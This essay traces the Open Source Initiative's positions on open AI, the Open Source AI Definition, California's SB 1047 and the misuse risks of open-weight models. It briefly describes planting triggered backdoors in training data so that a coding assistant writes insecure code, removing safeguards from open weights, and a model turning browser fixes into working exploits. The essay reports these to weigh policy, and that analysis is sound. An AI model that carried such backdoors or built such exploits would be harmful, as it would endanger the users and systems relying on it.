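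Villa had told OSI's 2022 panel that licence terms restrain large organisations much better than individual bad actors, and NTIA also observed that licence restrictions can be hard to enforce. By refusing to accept such restrictions, OSI therefore gives up little protection against the worst misuse, which they would probably not prevent anyway. It gives up more where the harmful use is legal and the user is a respectable organisation. OSI's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* reports that the licences' creators also hoped to establish norms in the AI community. Norms can have some effect even if nobody sues.

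Zuzanna Warso, director of research at the nonprofit Open Future and a participant in OSI's drafting process, objected to leaving ethics out. She called it a myth that technology is neutral and that ethics can be "out of scope". She suspected that people in the open source movement knew this but needed the myth to hold a loose coalition together.

Warso has a good point, and OSI's own letter supports it. OSI defended the freedom to use a system for any purpose by arguing that it leads to good outcomes for society. That is an ethical argument, and it raises the question of whether the bad outcomes might sometimes outweigh the good. OSI could reply that people can judge a general rule without judging every use, as supporters of free speech do when they defend the right to publish things they dislike. This seems to be the best defence of Maffulli's position, but it only works if somebody does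 judge the rule, and judges it again when the technology changes.

### California's SB 1047

While NTIA was gathering comments, the California legislature was considering a bill that did contain a threshold, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener had introduced early in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, describes the bill as it stood then. It would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with some very large fine-tuned versions of them. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

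Developers would also have needed the ability to shut a model down, but only for copies they controlled. The committee cited this limit to reassure people that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. The limit also meant that the shutdown rule would not have covered other people's copies of a dangerous open-weight model, so preventing harm from such models would have depended almost entirely on the decision to release them.

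Neither Maffulli nor OSI appears to have made a public statement on SB 1047, but other open AI organisations did. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they supported his aims but thought the bill would harm open source developers. They found the required "reasonable assurance" of safety too vague, especially because it covered versions of a model that other people had modified. They compared the developer of an open model to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

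The worry about modified versions is reasonable, because a developer cannot test every change that others might make. But the ransom note is a poor comparison, because a kidnapper can write one by hand and a word processor adds almost no risk. The bill targeted models that might make mass casualties substantially more likely.

The three organisations also complained that the bill's definition of an open source AI model left out many of the ways developers release models, often with legal or technical limits meant to keep their use legal and safe. They suggested that Wiener consider working with a body such as OSI on a legal definition covering the whole range. The suggestion acknowledged OSI's standing but fit poorly with its own draft definition, which required freedom to use a system for any purpose. Under that draft, many of the models that Mozilla and its co-signatories wanted to include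 would not have qualified as open source.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Mozilla (2024) urged Governor Gavin Newsom to consider the serious harm it might do to open source. The Brookings Institution's *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argued that opponents had misdescribed several provisions, including the kill switch. Newsom vetoed the bill in late September, to the relief of the startup advocacy group Engine (*Veto of controversial AI bill opens door to better approaches*). He then convened a group of experts on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

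In a later guide for state and federal lawmakers, announced in *New resource on AI & Open Source for U.S. policymakers*, OSI gave the general advice that they avoid making open source developers responsible for what others do with their code. This is a sound default for ordinary software. For a model that met SB 1047's description of unreasonable risk, it would put responsibility on the person who misused the model, after the developer had already made it available to everyone.

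## The Open Source AI Definition and the test of stronger open models, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, OSI asked the US government to encourage Open Source AI, though it had not yet decided exactly what the term meant. It released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) that October, at the All Things Open conference.

### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) based the definition on the four freedoms of free software. Anyone may use an Open Source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. To study and modify an ordinary program, people need its source code. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, so OSI had to work out what people would need to study and modify an AI system.

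The Open Source AI Definition requires the developer to release the weights on terms that protect the four freedoms, along with all the code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the training data. It also requires what it calls data information, a description of the training data that would let a skilled person build a "substantially equivalent system". The developer has to describe all the data, explain how it obtained, selected and labelled them, and list where others can download or buy whatever is available. A developer that wants to call only its weights open source has to meet the same requirements.

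A hospital that trains a model on patient records can therefore keep the records private, but it has to describe them well enough for another hospital to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* adds that developers must share any data that others may legally redistribute. The definition asks only for a description and directions to the data, so the two texts do not quite match.

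The definition sets no safety requirements, so a model can meet all its terms and still be too dangerous to release. OSI said the definition neither enforces nor prevents responsible development, and called the responsible use of AI, including government regulation, "a separate conversation". That fits Maffulli's remark that judging uses was not OSI's job.

When explaining why developers must release their training code, OSI also wrote that AI and software are radically different and that "drawing comparisons between them is rarely productive". Seven months earlier, however, it had told NTIA that the software experience was "highly relevant" to AI. If comparing AI with software is a poor way to decide what developers should release, it may also be a poor way to predict what happens once they release it.

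### What an outside auditor can check

While drafting the definition, OSI had volunteers test it on existing models. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed. Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed. OSI said these results were not certifications, and it did not list Meta's newer Llama 3.1. But Davies reported in *What is open source AI?*, a Euronews article, that Meta let developers download and customise Llama 3.1 without specifying where it got the training data.

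A researcher might suspect that a chat model recommends weaker painkillers to women than to men with the same symptoms. If the model is closed, she can send it thousands of pairs of questions that differ only in the patient's sex and compare the answers. This may well demonstrate the bias, but she sees only the answers, and the developer can change the model halfway through her study or close her account.

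With Llama 3.1, she can run the same test on a copy that never changes. She can also study what happens inside the network and fine-tune the model to see whether the bias goes away. She still can't find out whether the bias came from old textbooks, internet forums or some choice Meta made in training. With OLMo, she can search the training data for passages that might have caused the bias and read the code that filtered the data. If she can pay for the computing, she can retrain the model without those passages.

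The best argument for Maffulli's view that weights alone do not deliver openness is that a startup with only the weights can adapt Meta's model but can't learn how to build one. He told Euronews that the "real innovation" lay in how companies pass their datasets through the training machinery, and that the companies did not want to release that code.

The extra materials matter less for misuse. An auditor checking whether somebody could turn a model into a hacking tool would mainly need to fine-tune and test it, which she can do with the weights. The training data could still show her, for example, whether the model had already learned from working exploits or might become much more capable if someone added them. Withers had described this gap in safety testing to NTIA. Because an attacker also needs little more than the weights, a developer that moves from open weights to full OSAID compliance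 gives auditors a good deal more to work with while adding little to what attackers can do.

### The argument over training data

Many open source developers thought OSI had asked for too little. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, said that simply applying that definition to AI would be better than OSAID, according to FOSS Force. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group for organisations' open source offices, quote two other positions. The Free Software Foundation would call a system nonfree if its developer withheld the training data, even for a good reason such as medical privacy, though it thought using such a system might be "ethically excusable". Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy did not yet know whether respecting users' rights required public training data, and expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

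*Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a post on OSI's own forum, objected on security grounds. The post argued that businesses could rely on a model from Meta or Mistral because of the maker's reputation, and because so many people used it that some flaws would come to light. They would have no such assurance about an unknown developer's model unless they could inspect its training data. For example, somebody could plant examples in the data that make a coding assistant write insecure programs whenever a certain phrase appears, and a written description of the data would probably not reveal them.

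OSI replied that requiring all the data would limit Open Source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, and that users who distrusted the withheld data could retrain the system without it. Retraining is a reasonable answer for a small medical model, but it is much less useful for a leading language model, which cost at least $10 million in computing to train even by Seger and colleagues' 2023 estimate. The critics are right that most users of such a model would have to trust the developer about whatever it withheld.

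Maffulli had taken OSI's side of this argument well before the final text. In February 2024, he said on Changelog's podcast *What exactly is Open Source AI?* that if people needed the original dataset, "then we're never going to have an open source AI". He had seen developers split and recombine models to create new abilities without retraining anything, which convinced him that people didn't need the dataset.

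That example also supports the opposite complaint. Some critics in the OSPO Alliance's slides thought OSAID was too restrictive, because developers had made thousands of versions of Llama without Meta's training code. Since people can already adapt a model using only its weights, the case for requiring more has to rest on the need to understand and rebuild it. OSI could fairly answer that the researcher with the painkiller question needs more than an adapted copy of the same model.

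### "The edge" and the value of the label

In the Euronews interview, Maffulli worried mainly about competition, fearing that society would be worse off if a handful of companies were "the only ones who have the edge" and access to innovation. He compared Meta to Microsoft, Oracle and Adobe, companies that invite others to build on their platforms and profit from that dependence. He said that Microsoft and Google had stopped using the term "open source" for models that were not fully open, but that talks with Meta had produced no result.

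The open source label was also gaining legal value. The EU's AI Act contains exemptions for open source AI, but lawmakers struggled to define what they were exempting, according to the Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), which covers two talks that Maffulli and Jordan Maris, OSI's EU policy analyst, gave in Amsterdam in August 2025. OSI argued that lawmakers had granted the exemptions because open source AI could contribute to research, innovation and growth. A company that hides its data and restricts who may use its model contributes less to these goals, so OSI did not want it to get lighter rules merely by calling the model open source.

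Maffulli told the Amsterdam audience that openness is a threshold rather than a spectrum, so a system that falls short of the minimum isn't open source. Lawmakers who write an exemption need a threshold like that, and OSAID gives them a much better one than a company's press release does. But OSAID measures only transparency and freedom of use, so lawmakers would need a separate test for danger to avoid exempting any dangerous systems that meet it.

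OSI did claim some safety benefit. According to its report, developers who know how the model they are building on was made can, among other things, assess its bias and safety and check for poisoned data. This helps a firm that wants its product to be safe, in the same way that a software patch helps a user who wants the problem fixed.

### What Maffulli said about misuse, and his departure

On Changelog, Maffulli said that a clause in Llama 2's licence forbidding illegal uses only looked innocent. He asked what would happen if somebody used the model to help a person decide about an abortion, or to get refugees out of a war zone when one of the governments involved considered the rescuers terrorists. He said that whether such uses are illegal depends on who is judging, and that such questions should be settled outside a licence. His examples show that a ban could catch harmless or admirable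 uses, but they don't address uses that nearly everyone condemns, such as fraud.

He also worried that an evil government or some other "evil actor" could now recognise him in the street from the pictures of himself he had posted online for years. He raised this while talking about who may collect data, and did not connect it with the release of weights.

His later interviews stayed closer to the definition. Tech Brew's *The divide over open-source AI, explained*, from June 2024, quotes him on why developers value information about a dataset and on Meta's use of the term "open source". David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, gives the article's warning about bioweapons. Neither Tech Brew nor Euronews quoted Maffulli on misuse. In April 2025 he wrote about the dispute over the label for scientists in a *Nature* essay, *'Open source' AI isn't truly open* (Maffulli, 2025),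 with a subtitle about how researchers could reclaim the term.

By then the definition had divided OSI's members. According to FOSS Force, some of them called its board election in early 2025 unfair, after several candidates who opposed OSAID were disqualified and questions arose about the count. Some people thought the handling of that election ultimately led to Maffulli's resignation. When OSI announced his departure that September, it mentioned only the work he was leaving to do.

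Maffulli made his most direct late remark on danger in *Keep changing*, his farewell post for the Open Source Initiative. He wrote that everyone from big tech to Melania Trump was trying to make sense of AI and that "the potential for damage is high". He did not say what damage he meant. The surrounding paragraphs are about policymakers who misunderstand AI and data, so he may have been thinking of bad laws as much as people misusing models.

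### OSI under Duane O'Brien

OSI wanted its next director to lead work on the "evolution" of OSAID, according to its notice of the vacancy. Deborah Bryant, the co-contact for the NTIA letter, ran the organisation until April 2026, when the Open Source Initiative (2026) appointed Duane O'Brien, who had led open source work at Capital One, Indeed and PayPal.

The following month, G7 ministers approved a shared vocabulary for openness in AI after three months of work with OSI, according to the Open Source Initiative (2026). Maffulli wrote on social media that the work he had led was "clearly paying off". But the ministers did not adopt his threshold. They described openness as a spectrum and offered tiers "moving beyond a purely binary vision". The top tier requires the full training data, a requirement OSAID's critics had wanted from the start.

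That summer, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that the US administration was considering closer scrutiny of Chinese open models. O'Brien (2026), in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*, a newsletter to OSI's members, objected to possible trade block-lists and executive orders against open weights and Open Source AI. He argued that limits on American access would not make the models disappear, and would leave Americans less able to study and secure models that the rest of the world kept using. He added that startups and small teams would suffer first.

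O'Brien's argument is strong for models that are already public, since no American order can recall a Chinese model from everyone's computers. It is weaker for unreleased models, which their developers can still withhold. He also defended open weights alongside Open Source AI, although the Open Source Initiative (OSI) continued to insist on the difference. OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), from the same month, repeated that people with only the weights may be unable to fully audit, improve or secure a system.

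The same article has figures that bear on Maffulli's fear about "the edge". Open models accounted for 20 per cent of usage but only 4 per cent of revenue, and by some measures they trailed closed models by 3 per cent on certain tasks. This is good news for companies that want an alternative to a closed service, but about 200 models accounted for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, found that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. The download figures fit that finding, since many people now use open models but most of them depend on a few developers' choices.

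Open-weight models also did much to narrow the edge. Five of the ten most used models in OSI's figures had an OSI-approved licence, but OSI cautioned that this did not mean they met OSAID. Maffulli's goal of wider access was therefore advancing partly through releases that he would not have called open source.

### Testing the argument on stronger models

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, founded Creative Commons and once sat on the board of the Free Software Foundation. Despite this support for openness, he said of freely available AI models, "You basically have a bomb that you're making available for free", in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, an interview from about 2024. He called it "obviously fallacious" to defend them by pointing to the success of open software, since nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every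 country a bomb.

Comparing models to a bomb is unfair in most cases, because a startup has no peaceful use for a bomb. Lessig thought open source projects were the only way AI would become accessible in the developing world, and that the models of the day were unlikely to pose a significant risk. He argued more carefully that people can believe in Linux without accepting every risk that comes with openness. He wanted technical protections first, such as safeguards that users cannot remove and kill switches built into chips, and said that none existed yet.

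Open models have since become far stronger. *How far behind are open models?* compared them with closed models on 17 tests. It found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Public tests may overstate how capable open models are, because developers can train models for those tests. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its combined index. Stanford HAI reported that Chinese labs were closing the gap.

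A four-month lag is a problem for NTIA's 2024 plan to use closed models as an early warning, because it leaves very little time to discover a dangerous ability, agree on a response and put it into effect.

The short lag also lowers the marginal risk of a release, since criminals may already be able to use a closed model that is nearly as good. But some risk remains, because users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and work unobserved. Even the companies that lobbied against limits in July 2026 acknowledged that the use of open models is hard to track and that this can complicate fighting cybercrime, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

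The best evidence for restraint in regulation comes from a randomised trial in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether 153 novices in a real laboratory completed a core set of tasks. This supports the signatories of the 2024 joint letter, who had asked for evidence of added risk before any restriction. It also suggests that knowing what to do is only part of the difficulty of laboratory work. However, the trial tested models from mid-2025, and both open and closed models have improved since then. The trial also doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

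The evidence on hacking is more worrying. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises a report of 29 October 2026 in which the model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A victim would have had to click only once.

This complicates the old argument that public code is safer. Publishing a fix lets other programmers check it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can now use a cheap model to exploit it before the update arrives. They could presumably do the same with a closed model of similar ability, though its provider might notice. Defenders can use these models too, and Firefox's developers could ship fixes faster. Until they do, attackers have an advantage that hardly existed when Maffulli signed the 2023 letter.

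Developers of open-weight models can leave material on cyberattacks out of the training data. This filtering is closer to what Lessig wanted than a trained refusal is, because a user can't simply restore an ability that the model never learned. But somebody with a private collection of exploits could still try to train the model on them, as Withers had warned.

A developer that met OSAID would have to publish its filtering code and describe how it filtered the data. Outsiders could then check whether it had removed what it claimed, but an attacker could also read the code to learn what to put back.
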